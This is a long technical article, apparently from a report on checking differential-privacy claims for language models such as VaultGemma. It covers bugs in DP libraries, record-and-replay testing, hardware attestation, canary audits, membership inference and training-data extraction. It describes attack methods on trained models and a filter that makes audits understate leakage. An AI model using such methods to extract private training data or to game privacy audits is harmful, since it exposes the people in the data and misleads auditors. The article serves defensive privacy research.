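Even a correct privacy calculation describes only the program the developer meant to run. The accountant takes the noise multiplier as given, so for VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614 it returns the same ε whether the program adds that much noise, half as much or none. Such a mistake doesn't make training fail, and less noise usually makes the model more accurate, so the developer has little reason to look for a bug.

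### A count with too little noise

Cebere and colleagues illustrate the most basic mistake with a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds noise. With three records the doubled count is 6 and with four it is 8, so one record can change it by 2. But the program sets the sensitivity to 1, which would be right for the count before doubling. It uses Laplace noise, a common choice for simple statistics, in which a value x has a probability density proportional to e^(−|x|·ε/sensitivity). At ε = 1, the densities of a result x for the two datasets have the ratio

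> e^(−|x − 8|) / e^(−|x − 6|) ≤ e²

The stated guarantee of ε = 1 allows a factor of e, or about 2.7. The real factor is e², or about 7.4, for every result of 8 or more, so the true ε is 2.

### Record and replay

An audit that compares only a program's final outputs needs many runs to detect an error like this, and doesn't show which line caused it. Cebere and colleagues wrote a testing tool, Re:cord-play, that checks the program's internal steps instead. It runs the program on one dataset and records the input, settings and output of every call to a function that adds noise. Then it runs the program on a neighboring dataset, but makes each of these calls return the output recorded in the first run.

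With the outputs frozen, only the inputs to the noise functions may differ between the two runs, and by no more than the declared sensitivity. In the counting example the inputs are 6 and 8, so the tool reports a violation. If anything else differs, such as the order of the calls, private data has influenced a part of the program that the proof treats as independent of it. An extended version, Re:cord-play-sample, also tests the noise functions themselves by running each one many times on its two recorded inputs.

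The tool needs the source code and control over the random numbers, and a developer must mark by hand the values that should stay the same. A violation it reports is a real error in the program's structure. A clean result is weaker evidence because it covers only the datasets and program branches used in the test.

### Twelve libraries

In February 2026 the team reported results for 12 open-source libraries, with 13 privacy violations. The summary table in the published version marks 12 problems in eight of the libraries:

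| Library and part tested | Error | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK, covariance | Uses the data from before cleaning | Sensitivity too low |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Ignores a column's upper limit | Sensitivity too low |
| Private-PGM, JAM | Underestimates the change in a difference | Sensitivity too low |
| Synthcity, PrivBayes | Noise can fall to zero | Wrong noise |
| MOSTLY AI, data engine | Spends ε twice and counts it once | Wrong budget |
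| MOSTLY AI, data engine | Exact statistics decide which routines run | Private data steers the program |
| Synthcity, PrivBayes | An exact score decides a later step | Private data steers the program |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Takes the list of categories from the data | Private data steers the program |
| dpmm, PrivBayes and AIM (two problems) | Takes the range of values from the data | Private data steers the program |
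| Opacus, DP-SGD | Takes the batch size from the size of the dataset | Private data steers the program |
| SmartNoise SQL, accountant | Overstates the budget spent | Too cautious |

The last error did not break privacy. The program left out a logarithm in one of its formulas for adding up ε, which made that formula's result far too large. The program therefore always used a more conservative formula and reported more privacy loss than necessary.

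The tool detected no violation in JAX Privacy, the library behind VaultGemma, or in the tested parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP and Google's differential privacy library. This is mildly reassuring about VaultGemma. But the audit used very small artificial datasets and programs running on one machine, while VaultGemma was trained on 2,048 chips. The audit would not have caught errors in distributing the work across them.

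Cebere and colleagues say they stopped testing each implementation at the first bug, so the number of violations does not measure how many bugs these libraries contain. They do, however, list two bugs each for Synthcity's PrivBayes and MOSTLY AI. The results are also weak evidence about language models, because most of the tested code produces statistics or artificial tables, and only Opacus and JAX Privacy train neural networks with DP-SGD.

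### How these errors happen

Some of the sensitivity errors were small coding mistakes. The SmartNoise function made a cleaned copy of the data, with extreme values cut off, but a wrong variable name made it calculate its result from the original. A single extreme record could therefore change the result by any amount, while the noise was large enough only for the cleaned copy. Diffprivlib, IBM's library, used each column's lower limit twice instead of using the lower and upper limits. For an age column with limits of 0 and 100, it would calculate a sensitivity of 0² instead of 100² and add no noise to that term.

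A less obvious mistake involved JAM, a method for making synthetic data. JAM ranks its options by the difference between two error scores. One record can raise one score by 2 and lower the other by 2, so the difference can change by 4. JAM's original code used 4, and the incorrect lower value seems to date from the method's move to Private-PGM. A later version of a correct research program may therefore still contain errors.

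MOSTLY AI's program had two private routines for columns of numbers, one to estimate the range and one to find common values. Each used the full ε, but the program counted only one of them, so columns that needed both actually used 2ε. In Synthcity, the formula for the noise included a subtraction that could equal zero, and when it did, the program released the exact value.

Private data can also leak through parts of a model that people don't usually think of as outputs. Diffprivlib's logistic regression, which sorts records into categories, took its list of categories from the training data. If the categories are diagnoses and only one patient has a rare disease, the model has a category for that disease only if the patient's record was in the data, and noise in the model's weights can't hide this. Cebere and colleagues recommend that users supply the list themselves, as public information.

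### Dividing by the batch size before clipping

The best-documented error in private training concerns Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits with an ε of only 0.21, a 30-fold improvement over earlier methods. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the privacy claim in *Debugging Differential Privacy* by adding one mislabelled image to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with the extra image and 100,000 without it, then tried to tell the two groups apart by how well each model predicted the wrong label.

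| | Result |
|---|---|
| Claimed ε | 0.21 |
| Models flagged, trained with the image | 4,922 of 100,000 |
| Models flagged, trained without it | 174 of 100,000 |
| Audited ε | above 2.79 |

With an ε of 0.21, the first rate should be at most about 1.2 times the second, apart from δ, but it was 28 times as high. The audited figure is lower than this ratio would suggest because it includes a wide margin for chance. According to Tramèr and colleagues, 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

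The cause was a division in the wrong place. Training software normally averages the error over a batch, so each example's gradient had already been divided by the batch size, 4,096, before the program clipped it at a limit C. One example could therefore still change the batch's average gradient by as much as C. But the program set the sensitivity to C/4,096, as if it had clipped full-size gradients and then averaged them, so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed. The true ε may be far above the audited 2.79.

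The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest checking the length of a batch's gradient. If one example can change the gradient by at most s, the gradient of B examples can't be longer than B·s. The original program failed this check.

A related mistake is to clip the gradients only after averaging them, which doesn't limit the influence of any single example. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) planted this bug in a program. An audit based on the whole trade-off curve detected it, but audits that tested only one (ε, δ) pair did not, so a program can pass an audit and still have a serious bug.

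### Opacus and the size of the dataset

Opacus, Meta's library for private training with PyTorch, is the faulty library most relevant to language models. Its error is in the last step of DP-SGD, which divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size. This is harmless if the divisor is fixed, but Opacus calculates it from the number of records in the dataset, which is private under the add-or-remove rule.

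Suppose a dataset of 1,000 records fills ten batches, so Opacus divides each update by 100. Without one of the records, the expected batch size is 99.9, which Opacus rounds down to 99, making the whole update, including its noise, about 1% larger. Cebere and colleagues write that the privacy loss shrinks as the dataset grows, so they treat this as a violation for small datasets. They found no other bug in the way Opacus sets up private training.

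*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, from May 2026, disputes that large datasets are safe. Each weight gets its own noise, so an update to a large model gives an observer many samples from which to estimate the size of the noise. The paper shows that the guarantee weakens as the number of weights grows. In one example, an attacker who correctly recognizes half of the cases in a single training step has a false positive rate below 20%, while the usual analysis puts that rate above 40%. Rounding adds to the problem in Opacus 1.5, where one missing record changes the divisor from 100 to 99 even with a million records in batches of 100.

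The paper also audited four published methods, three of them built on Opacus, and measured more leakage than the usual analysis allows. These audits used small datasets because large ones would have taken too much computing time, so the evidence for large datasets is theoretical.

This gap in the proof is probably a minor danger in practice. The divisor depends on the number of records, not their contents. To learn anything about one person from it, an observer would need to know exactly how many other records the dataset holds. A developer can avoid the problem by entering the dataset size as a fixed, public number. The problem also doesn't arise under VaultGemma's zeroing-out rule, because blanking a sequence leaves the number of sequences unchanged.

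### Rounding, random seeds and invalid numbers

Privacy proofs treat noise as an exact real number, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between the numbers they can store are smaller near zero. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that this can break a privacy guarantee. As a simplified example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If the true value is 0, adding noise of 0.0123 gives 0.0123. If the true value is 1, getting 0.0123 would require noise of -0.9877, which has four significant digits. The nearest values the computer can store are -0.988 and -0.987, which give 0.012 and 0.013. Anyone who sees 0.0123 therefore knows that the true value was not 1, however large the noise was on average.

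Tumult Labs' *Tiny bits matter* shows the same effect for ordinary 64-bit numbers. Noise added to 1 always gives a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, while noise added to 0 may not. The flaw is most serious for published statistics, where readers see the noisy number itself. In a language model, later training steps change and round the weights thousands of times, which probably makes the flaw much harder to exploit. The privacy proof still doesn't apply unless the developer accounts for rounding.

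*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) also mentions random seeds among known sources of error. A seed is the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. Someone who learns the seed can work out the noise exactly, which removes the privacy protection.

Cebere and colleagues also tried infinite values and NaN, the value computers use for an undefined number. Any comparison with NaN is false, so code that clips only values above a limit leaves NaN unclipped, and it can spread to the final result. Opacus's DP-SGD mishandled both. The researchers note that the libraries' developers probably never meant to support such inputs, but a company with messy data should remove them before training.

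### Fixes and new reports

It is unclear how many of these bugs developers have fixed. Cebere and colleagues told the libraries' maintainers and gave them 60 days before publishing the details, but in the version published in the 2026 conference proceedings, they still only promise to report the outcome. Someone had reported a similar problem with Opacus's divisor more than two years earlier, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* still describes it in Opacus 1.5.4. A developer who relies on one of these libraries should therefore be able to name the exact version and explain how it handles the known bugs.

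Users have reported two other Opacus problems since the audit. In April 2026, MN-NR (2026), a GitHub user, proposed a fix for training runs that pick some examples more often than others. Opacus calculated the sampling rate from the number of batches instead of the number of records, which used up the privacy budget 100 to 1,000 times faster than expected. A month later, another user found that private fine-tuning of GPT-2 did nothing when Opacus ran with a recent version of PEFT, a popular fine-tuning library. In *The DP-LoRA silent corruption*, imranahamed describes a training step that finished without an error message but left the weights it was meant to train unchanged. Neither report shows a privacy leak. However, a developer who measured only leakage could mistake the second failure for excellent privacy, because a model that learns nothing from the data reveals nothing about it.

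### Libraries and languages that track sensitivity

Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics would prevent the count with too little noise, because they let developers combine only functions whose effect on sensitivity is already recorded in the library. If a program doubles a count, the library doubles the noise. Cebere and colleagues sensibly recommend these libraries over hand-written code, though one of the team, Damien Desfontaines, helped to write Tumult Analytics. The audit didn't test Tumult Analytics, because that library runs on many machines at once, so its results are not evidence that Tumult Analytics has no bugs.

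The main drawback is that a company may have to rewrite much of its existing software. Steps outside the library also remain unchecked, such as a script that reads a column's range from the raw data before passing it on. A widely used library may not be of this kind. *DPrivBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge privacy claims, lists Opacus among tools with human-verified building blocks.

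In April 2026, *DPrivBench* recommended using language models to help design algorithms and do a first check, and verified libraries for deployment. Newer models may be better reviewers. But the benchmark covers descriptions of algorithms, and the error in Backpropagation Clipping arose when the description was turned into code.

Some programming languages have a built-in privacy check, so a program that adds too little noise doesn't compile. This rules out whole classes of bugs, but few companies use these languages, because they are hard to learn and to combine with existing software. According to Xiang and colleagues, formal verification tools often can't handle guarantees with a δ, which DP-SGD needs, or algorithms that are part of a larger program.

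*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) has a narrower scope. It presents SampCert, a set of definitions and noise generators with proofs verified by the proof checker Lean. Developers can use the generators directly in other software, and the generators avoid the floating-point flaw because they produce whole numbers. SampCert does not yet rule out timing leaks, in which a program's running time reveals something about the noise it drew. Even a perfect noise generator wouldn't have fixed the counting program, because the program would still have requested too little noise.

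### Proof that the published code ran

An outsider who finds no bug in a developer's published code still has to trust that the developer ran that code. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs that can show, without revealing the data, that a computation followed a stated algorithm. Cebere and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't show that the algorithm satisfies the ε its developer claims.

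Google now uses secure hardware to do something similar for Gboard. In October 2025 *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) described a system for collecting statistics, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, extended it to training. Google Research announced the training system in October 2026 in a post with the same title. It works as follows:

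1. **Publish the program.** Google puts the training program in a public log, together with digital fingerprints of the software that runs it.
2. **Encrypt the data.** Each phone checks the log, encrypts its typing data and attaches a policy that permits only the listed programs to use it.
3. **Check the software.** A key service, which also runs on secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to software that matches the policy.
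4. **Release the results.** The program trains the model inside the secure hardware and releases only the results that its code specifies.

Attestation is the hardware's confirmation that it is running particular software. With it, outsiders can read the privacy code and know that the server ran it, while Google's operators can't read the data. Ponomareva and colleagues describe this as moving trust from the operator to the hardware and the code.

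The system also prevents an error in the privacy budget. If a program crashes and repeats a training round with new noise, anyone who sees both results learns more than the privacy accounting covers. The hardware therefore blocks restarts from any point before the last published result. If a program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume only from round 200 or later.

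Attestation didn't make the keyboard worse. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with the new English model as with the old one, and the new model used a third of the privacy budget. By a rough conversion, its ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ was about 2.7, down from 5. Most of the privacy improvement probably came from collecting the data before training, which let Google spread each phone's contributions evenly.

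But attestation would not have caught the error in the counting program. The hardware would have confirmed that the published program ran, and that program used a sensitivity of 1. Daly and colleagues rely on each program's author to make the results private and on outside readers to check the program. The demonstration program in their paper shows why this check is necessary. It adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a sum. If one record raises that sum by 1, a result that was impossible without the record appears once in 21 times, so δ would be at least 1/21, or nearly 5%. The program only illustrates how to use the system and is not meant for real data, but the hardware would run it just as it would run a correct one.

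Readers also have to trust the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have known security weaknesses. Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Larger models may need secure graphics processors and faster connections between machines. For a model as large as VaultGemma, outsiders can inspect the privacy library, but they still have to trust the developer about which code produced the weights.

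## Audit the trained model with planted examples

In a privacy audit, the auditor creates artificial examples, called canaries, adds some of them to the training data, and then tries to tell from the finished model which ones it trained on. Tramèr and colleagues refuted the claimed ε of 0.21 this way, but they had to train 200,000 small networks. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large language model even twice, so recent research has tried to get a useful bound on ε from a single training run or from an existing model.

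### From guesses to a lower bound

Suppose an auditor writes 2,000 canaries, picks 1,000 of them at random to plant, and holds back the rest. After training, the auditor flags every canary that the model predicts unusually well. The true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the shares of planted and held-back canaries that the auditor flags. Solving the limit that DP sets on them, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, for ε gives a lower bound:

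> ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the auditor flags 200 of 1,000 planted canaries and 10 of 1,000 held-back ones, the rates are 20% and 1%. With a negligible δ, the estimate of ε is ln 20, or about 3.0.

Some of that could be luck, so the auditor replaces each rate with a cautious limit. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, gives a true positive rate of at least 17.9% and a false positive rate of at most 1.7%, each with 95% confidence. These limits give a lower bound on ε of about 2.4, down from the raw estimate of 3.0, with at least 90% confidence. This would refute a claim of ε = 2, which allows a true positive rate of at most 12.5% when the false positive rate is 1.7%, but not a claim of ε = 2.5.

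Xiang and colleagues also give a symmetric formula, ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), for an auditor who is better at recognizing canaries left out of training. This formula gives only 0.2 in the example. The auditor can use the larger of the two values.

The number of canaries limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. Even if the auditor flagged all 1,000 planted canaries and none of the unplanted ones, the conservative upper limit on the false positive rate would still be 0.3%, and the lower bound on ε would be about 5.8. An audit of this size therefore could not refute a claim of ε = 8, however much the model leaked.

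The auditor also has to choose the rule for flagging canaries before seeing the results. Trying many rules and reporting the best one overstates the leakage. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) points out that several well-known audits did this. Those audits also assumed that the leakage follows a Gaussian trade-off curve, which let them report a high ε from fairly few models. Both practices can inflate the result, so an audited ε is a strict lower bound only if the auditor avoided them.

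### Many training runs or one

The calculation above treats the 2,000 guesses as independent, which is strictly correct only if each guess comes from a separate training run. Early audits, like the one by Tramèr and colleagues, therefore made only one guess per model. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* that such audits usually require hundreds of training runs, if not thousands. For VaultGemma, each run would have needed 2,048 chips.

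In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to get a valid bound from one training run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to plant it, and trains a single model. The auditor then guesses "planted" for the canaries that the model predicts best and "held back" for those it predicts worst, and can skip any in between.

Each canary had a 50% chance of being in the data, and the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the chance that a guess is correct is at most

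> e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

or 88% at ε = 2. Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses obeys the matching limit, even though all the guesses depend on the same model. With the numbers from the example, the auditor guessed "planted" 210 times and was right 200 times. If ε were 2, the expected number of correct guesses would be at most 185, and 200 would come up less than once in a thousand audits. Leaving δ aside, the lower bound is again about 2.4.

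This method takes little extra computation if the developer plants the canaries in the real training run, but the released model is then trained on them. Its statistics can also underestimate the privacy loss. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the simplest case, a sum with Gaussian noise whose exact privacy loss is known. Even under ideal conditions, neither Steinke's method nor a 2024 improvement on it could reach the known value. The paper's own method reaches it by using the whole trade-off curve and accounting for the auditor reporting only the most confident guesses. Some of the gap between proved and audited values in earlier one-run audits therefore came from the statistical methods rather than the models.

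### Auditing a model that already exists

An outsider can't plant examples in the training data of a model that a company has already trained, so an outside auditor needs some text that was certainly in the data and some that certainly wasn't. The obvious method, comparing text from before the training date with text from after it, can give badly misleading results.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that ignores its training data and always returns the same output. It leaks nothing, so its true ε is 0. But if the known training examples are books published before 2020 and the non-training examples are books published after 2023, anyone can tell most of them apart by vocabulary and topic, and a careless audit would count this as leakage.

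They compare planting canaries at random to a clinical trial, and auditing a finished model to an observational study, where the groups may have differed from the start. Their remedy comes from such studies. They estimate each text's propensity score, the probability that it was in the training data judging by the text alone, and correct the audit for it in one of two ways:

- **For the whole audit.** The first correction treats the difference between the two sets of texts as if it were a separate leak, and uses the composition rule to remove its share from the total. This can be very cautious if the texts differ a lot.
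- **For each guess.** The second correction asks how much the model adds to what the text already gives away. If a book's vocabulary makes it 90% likely to be a training book, the odds are 9 to 1 before anyone consults the model. At ε = 1 the model can raise them to about 24 to 1, or 96%. An auditor who assumed even odds would take the same 96% as evidence of an ε of 3.2.

The method gave bounds above zero for GPT-2 small, using Wikipedia passages as training text and machine-written passages for comparison. Its weak point is the propensity score, which the auditor has to estimate. The method allows for uncertainty in the estimate and includes a test for rejecting bad estimates. But if the estimate leaves out a clue that the membership test uses, the audit will probably count that clue as leakage. The correction also needs texts that could plausibly have come from either group.

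*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using random strings that are already in the training data. Web pages and computer code contain many of these, such as shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (fixed-length strings that programs compute from files). RefinedWeb, a large web dataset, contains 16,989 of them. Because the format is known, an auditor can generate as many new strings of the same kind as needed. Each new string had the same chance of ending up in the training data as the real one, so the two groups don't differ in style or date.

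The auditor mixes each real string with newly generated ones and picks the string that the model seems to know best. With c candidates, the chance of picking the real one is at most

> e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

More candidates let an auditor test larger values of ε. If ε = 5 holds, an auditor choosing between two candidates can be right at most 99.3% of the time, so even a perfect score on 197 strings would not contradict it. With 32 candidates the limit falls to 83%, and a perfect score would easily refute the claim. Rossi and colleagues tested this by privately fine-tuning small Pythia models, which have public training data, on 197 identifiers. More candidates gave better bounds when ε was large, but fewer worked better when it was small.

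They also tested Pythia-12B, which was trained without DP. They report the AUC, the probability that a membership test scores a random training example above a random non-training example, so guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the identifiers | AUC, training data | AUC, data not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (computer code) | 71.8% | 51.1% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 50.3% | 50.9% |
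| Whole dataset | 58.6% | 50.3% |

The comparison is fair because the test does no better than guessing when there is nothing to find, as the last column shows. This test could not detect the StackExchange identifiers. But when Rossi and colleagues combined several tests over 100 identifiers, they correctly recognized StackExchange as training data. A signal too weak to show that one record was in the training data can still show that a collection of records was, and a guarantee for single records limits this only weakly.

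The identifiers test a guarantee under replacement, because one string takes the place of another. The ε for replacement can be twice the ε for adding or removing a record, so an audited value of 3 would not refute an add-or-remove claim of ε = 2. The auditor also needs to know how often a string occurs, since a hash copied into ten documents may belong to ten privacy units.

| Design | Extra training runs | What the auditor needs |
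|---|---|---|
| Many runs | Hundreds to thousands | Control of the whole training process |
| One run | None, if the real run includes the canaries | Permission to plant canaries at random |
| Correction for differences between texts | None | Known training texts, similar texts from elsewhere, and the model's predictions |
| Natural identifiers | None | Known identifiers in the training data, and the model's predictions |

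### What audits of language models have found

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the first meaningful bound for a privately trained language model under realistic conditions. Its auditor can plant text but not gradients, trains no extra models and sees only the probabilities that the final model gives to words.

"Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models" argues that developers had been planting the wrong canaries. Reports on models such as Gemini used strings of random tokens, which a model may not learn easily. The paper's best canaries end with a token that occurs nowhere else in the training data, so the model can learn when to use it only from the canaries. On a small Qwen model fine-tuned without DP, an auditor who accepted 1% false positives recognized 49.6% of these canaries, compared with 4.2% of the random ones.

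They then fine-tuned models with a proved ε of 4. Each audit used 1,000 canaries, half of them planted, and the auditor made 100 guesses. The table compares their results, at 95% confidence, with those of two audits of image classifiers.

| Model | What the auditor planted | Proved ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, average of four experiments | Random tokens | 4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 small, average of four experiments | Text with a new token | 4 | 1.0 |
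| Pythia-160M | Text with a new token | 4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Text with a new token | 4 | 1.3 |
| Photograph classifier (Steinke and colleagues) | Images | 4 | 1.3 |
| Digit classifier (Nasr and colleagues) | Gradients | 2 | close to 2 |

An audited ε of 1.3 means about 85 of the 100 guesses were correct, while the guarantee allows about 98. With so few guesses, even a perfect score would have given an audited ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence.

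The audits worked only under favourable conditions. In the main experiments, the model was trained on each planted canary about 100 times. When it was trained on each one about once, with noise adjusted to keep ε at 4, the audited value was 0. The value was also 0 when the model was trained to predict every word of the canary, as in pretraining, instead of only the final token. VaultGemma was trained on each sequence about four times and to predict every word, so a similar audit would probably have found nothing, whether or not the code was correct.

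Better canaries can partly solve this. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write canaries at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The results read like strange emails, unusual enough to stand out but close enough to normal text for the audited model to learn. Because they contain no private data, auditors can read them and plant several copies without exposing anyone.

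The team planted 3,000 of the new canaries in the Enron emails, held back another 3,000 and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B without DP. These canaries were easier to detect than random tokens, real emails or template sentences with invented personal details. In tests with private training on a smaller Gemma model, they revealed leakage in cases where every other kind of canary gave an "insignificant" result.

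Mitchell and colleagues measure leakage by μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, and count any value below 1.35 as insignificant. But at δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 1.35 corresponds to an ε slightly above 6, which few people would call private. Most of their experiments also planted ten copies of each canary, so those results describe groups of ten records and can't be compared directly with a guarantee for a single record.

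Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic text, which companies sometimes release instead of a model. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) had found in *The Canary's Echo* that canaries designed for testing a model work less well when the auditor sees only text the model wrote. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on the synthetic text and tested it for the original canaries. This detected much more than a search for similar phrases, and they could reconstruct parts of some canaries. Releasing only the synthetic text still leaked considerably less than releasing the model. The generator had no DP in these tests, so the results don't contradict the post-processing rule.

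### Membership tests on ordinary pretraining

A low audited ε is less reassuring if a model trained without DP would score just as low. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. Earlier studies had mostly used weak tests that examine only the model in question. Some reported an AUC of about 80%, but their training text and comparison text came from different dates. In fair comparisons, such tests often barely beat guessing, and it was unclear whether the tests were too weak or the models leaked little.

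Hayes and colleagues used one of the strongest known tests, which compares the model with many reference models. Some reference models trained on a given text and others did not, so the auditor learns how well a model usually predicts that text in each case. The team trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters, all without DP, and used 128 reference models for each test. Using 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

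| Parameters | AUC after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 59.2% |
| 85 million | 69.9% |
| 302 million | 68.9% |
| 489 million | 54.7% |
| 604 million | 65.4% |
| 1,018 million | 55.3% |

The test clearly works, but on the largest model it is only slightly better than guessing. It did not work consistently better or worse as models got larger, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. Repeating the training data mattered more than model size. For a 44-million-parameter model, the test's AUC was 62.0% after one pass through the data and 74.4% after two passes through half as much data.

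An auditor could therefore find very little leakage in a large model that has no privacy protection, which may be good news for most of the people in its training data. But an audit that finds no leakage in a privately trained model doesn't show that DP prevented it. AUC is also an average over many examples, a few of which may be much more exposed than the rest. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it, so a membership test can't replace an extraction test.

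### Why audits by text fall short of the proof

Nasr and colleagues almost reached the proved bound because their simulated attacker could choose the canary's gradient. The proof covers the case where one example pushes the weights by the full clipping limit C in every step that uses it, always in a direction that no other example affects. An attacker can create this case by setting the gradient directly. Training on a sentence usually doesn't create it, because the sentence's gradient shrinks as the model learns it and other sentences push on the same weights.

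According to Modi and colleagues, audits have come within about 30% of the proved ε in several settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. One of these audits used planted images instead of gradients, though Boglioni and colleagues note that its training started from weights chosen to be as revealing as possible. The ε proved for DP-SGD is therefore close to the actual privacy loss against the strongest attackers. It may be far above the actual loss against someone who can only plant ordinary text and query the finished model, but nobody has proved a smaller ε for that case.

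When an audit of a language model gives an ε of 1 and the proof gives 4, the model may leak less than the proof allows, the proof may overstate what a realistic attacker could learn, or the audit may be weak. Weak auditing clearly explains part of the difference, since Panda and colleagues raised the average audited ε for GPT-2 small from 0.1 to 1.0 just by changing the canaries, with the same proved ε.

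Boglioni and colleagues found something similar for image classifiers. They optimized the canaries' pixels to make them easier for an audit to detect, which more than doubled the audited ε in some settings. Images optimized on a small network trained without DP also worked on larger, privately trained networks. Canaries for text may improve in the same way, so today's low audited values are likely to rise.

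### A filter that lowers only the audited value

In August 2026 Modi and colleagues showed how far apart the two values can be. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly removes the training examples with the largest gradients in each category. Canaries tend to have large gradients because they are unusual, so the filter usually catches them early. Over a whole run it removed 8.3% of a dataset of handwritten digits and 10% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. These are some of the results for models with a proved ε of 10:

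| Planted image | Dataset | Audited ε without the filter | Audited ε with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built along the direction in which the data vary least | Digits | 3.46 | 0 |
| Altered to fool the classifier | Digits | 3.03 | 0 |
| Built along the direction in which the data vary least | Photographs | 2.93 | 0 |
| Given a wrong label | Digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |

Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point in these tests. The zeros are more striking because the researchers used both shortcuts that tend to inflate an audited ε. They tested only classifiers of images and shopping records, so it is unclear how well such a filter would work for language models.

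The proved ε stays at 10 because the filter scores each example using only that example and the current private model. Suppose the filter removes the five highest-scoring examples, including Maria's. If Maria's example weren't in the dataset, the filter would remove the other four and the sixth-highest. The two filtered datasets would still differ by one example, the sixth-highest, so the original proof still applies.

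An audited ε of 0 is therefore compatible with a proved ε of 10, and the true value could be anywhere between them. Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered training is more private, or existing tests miss some leaks. The filter probably provides some real protection, because a model can't learn anything more from a record after the filter removes it. But the filter may also remove unusual records that belong to real people, and the model then works less well for people like them.

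The filter can make leakage worse. In one test on the digits, the attacker planted two large groups of gradients that cancelled each other out. Without the filter, the audited ε for the whole group was 4.43. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, and ε rose to 27.26. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the guarantee is far weaker for hundreds of canaries together than for one. The attacker also had to control gradients and know the filter's settings, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect with planted images.

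An earlier defence called HAMP, which had no privacy proof, shows how a defence can pass existing tests and fail a new one. It hid how confident a classifier was in its answers, which defeated the usual membership tests. Other researchers designed a test that uses only whether the answers are correct. Modi and colleagues repeated that test on mislabelled canaries and recognized 28.5% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Against their own filter, without DP, the same test recognized 0.95%.

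A developer who reports a low audited ε should therefore also report the proven ε, describe the canaries and how often the model trained on them, and say whether any filter could have removed them.

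## Test for memorization: the case of VaultGemma

VaultGemma's training is over, so nobody can now plant canaries in its pretraining data. But anyone can download the model, give it the start of a passage and see whether it produces the rest. Google detected no memorization when it did this, but a team at the University of Illinois got the model to reproduce 7.6% of their passages exactly.

### Google's test

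The technical report *VaultGemma* describes a test of discoverable extraction on about a million samples of training text, "distributed uniformly across different corpora". The team counted both exact matches and approximate ones, where the output was within a 10% edit distance of the original. The model produced no matches of either kind.

Google found some memorization in every earlier Gemma model, so its method can detect it. It found none in VaultGemma, and newer training methods don't explain that result because VaultGemma used the older architecture and recipe of Gemma 2. Those methods had already reduced memorization without DP. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found significantly less memorization in Gemma 3 than in all previous models, and no personal information in the text that Gemma 3 had memorized. Finding no personal information in a test of this kind is therefore weak evidence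 that DP was the reason.

Finding no matches in a million samples is strong evidence that VaultGemma rarely reproduces typical training text. If the samples are representative of the training data, it reproduces fewer than about three passages in a million, with 95% confidence. But the 13 trillion training tokens make about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so that limit could still mean up to about 390,000 reproduced passages.

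### The Illinois test

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for text that a model was likely to have memorized. They took 15,000 passages of the Pile, a public collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text, from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022). This was a contest in extracting text from GPT-Neo 1.3B, which was trained on the Pile without DP. To make the passages "somewhat easy-to-extract", the organizers kept only those that a model could finish correctly when given enough of the preceding text, and whose first 50 tokens have only one continuation in the Pile.

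Diwan and colleagues report that each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile. After converting the text to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 usable passages. The table shows how many of these each model completed.

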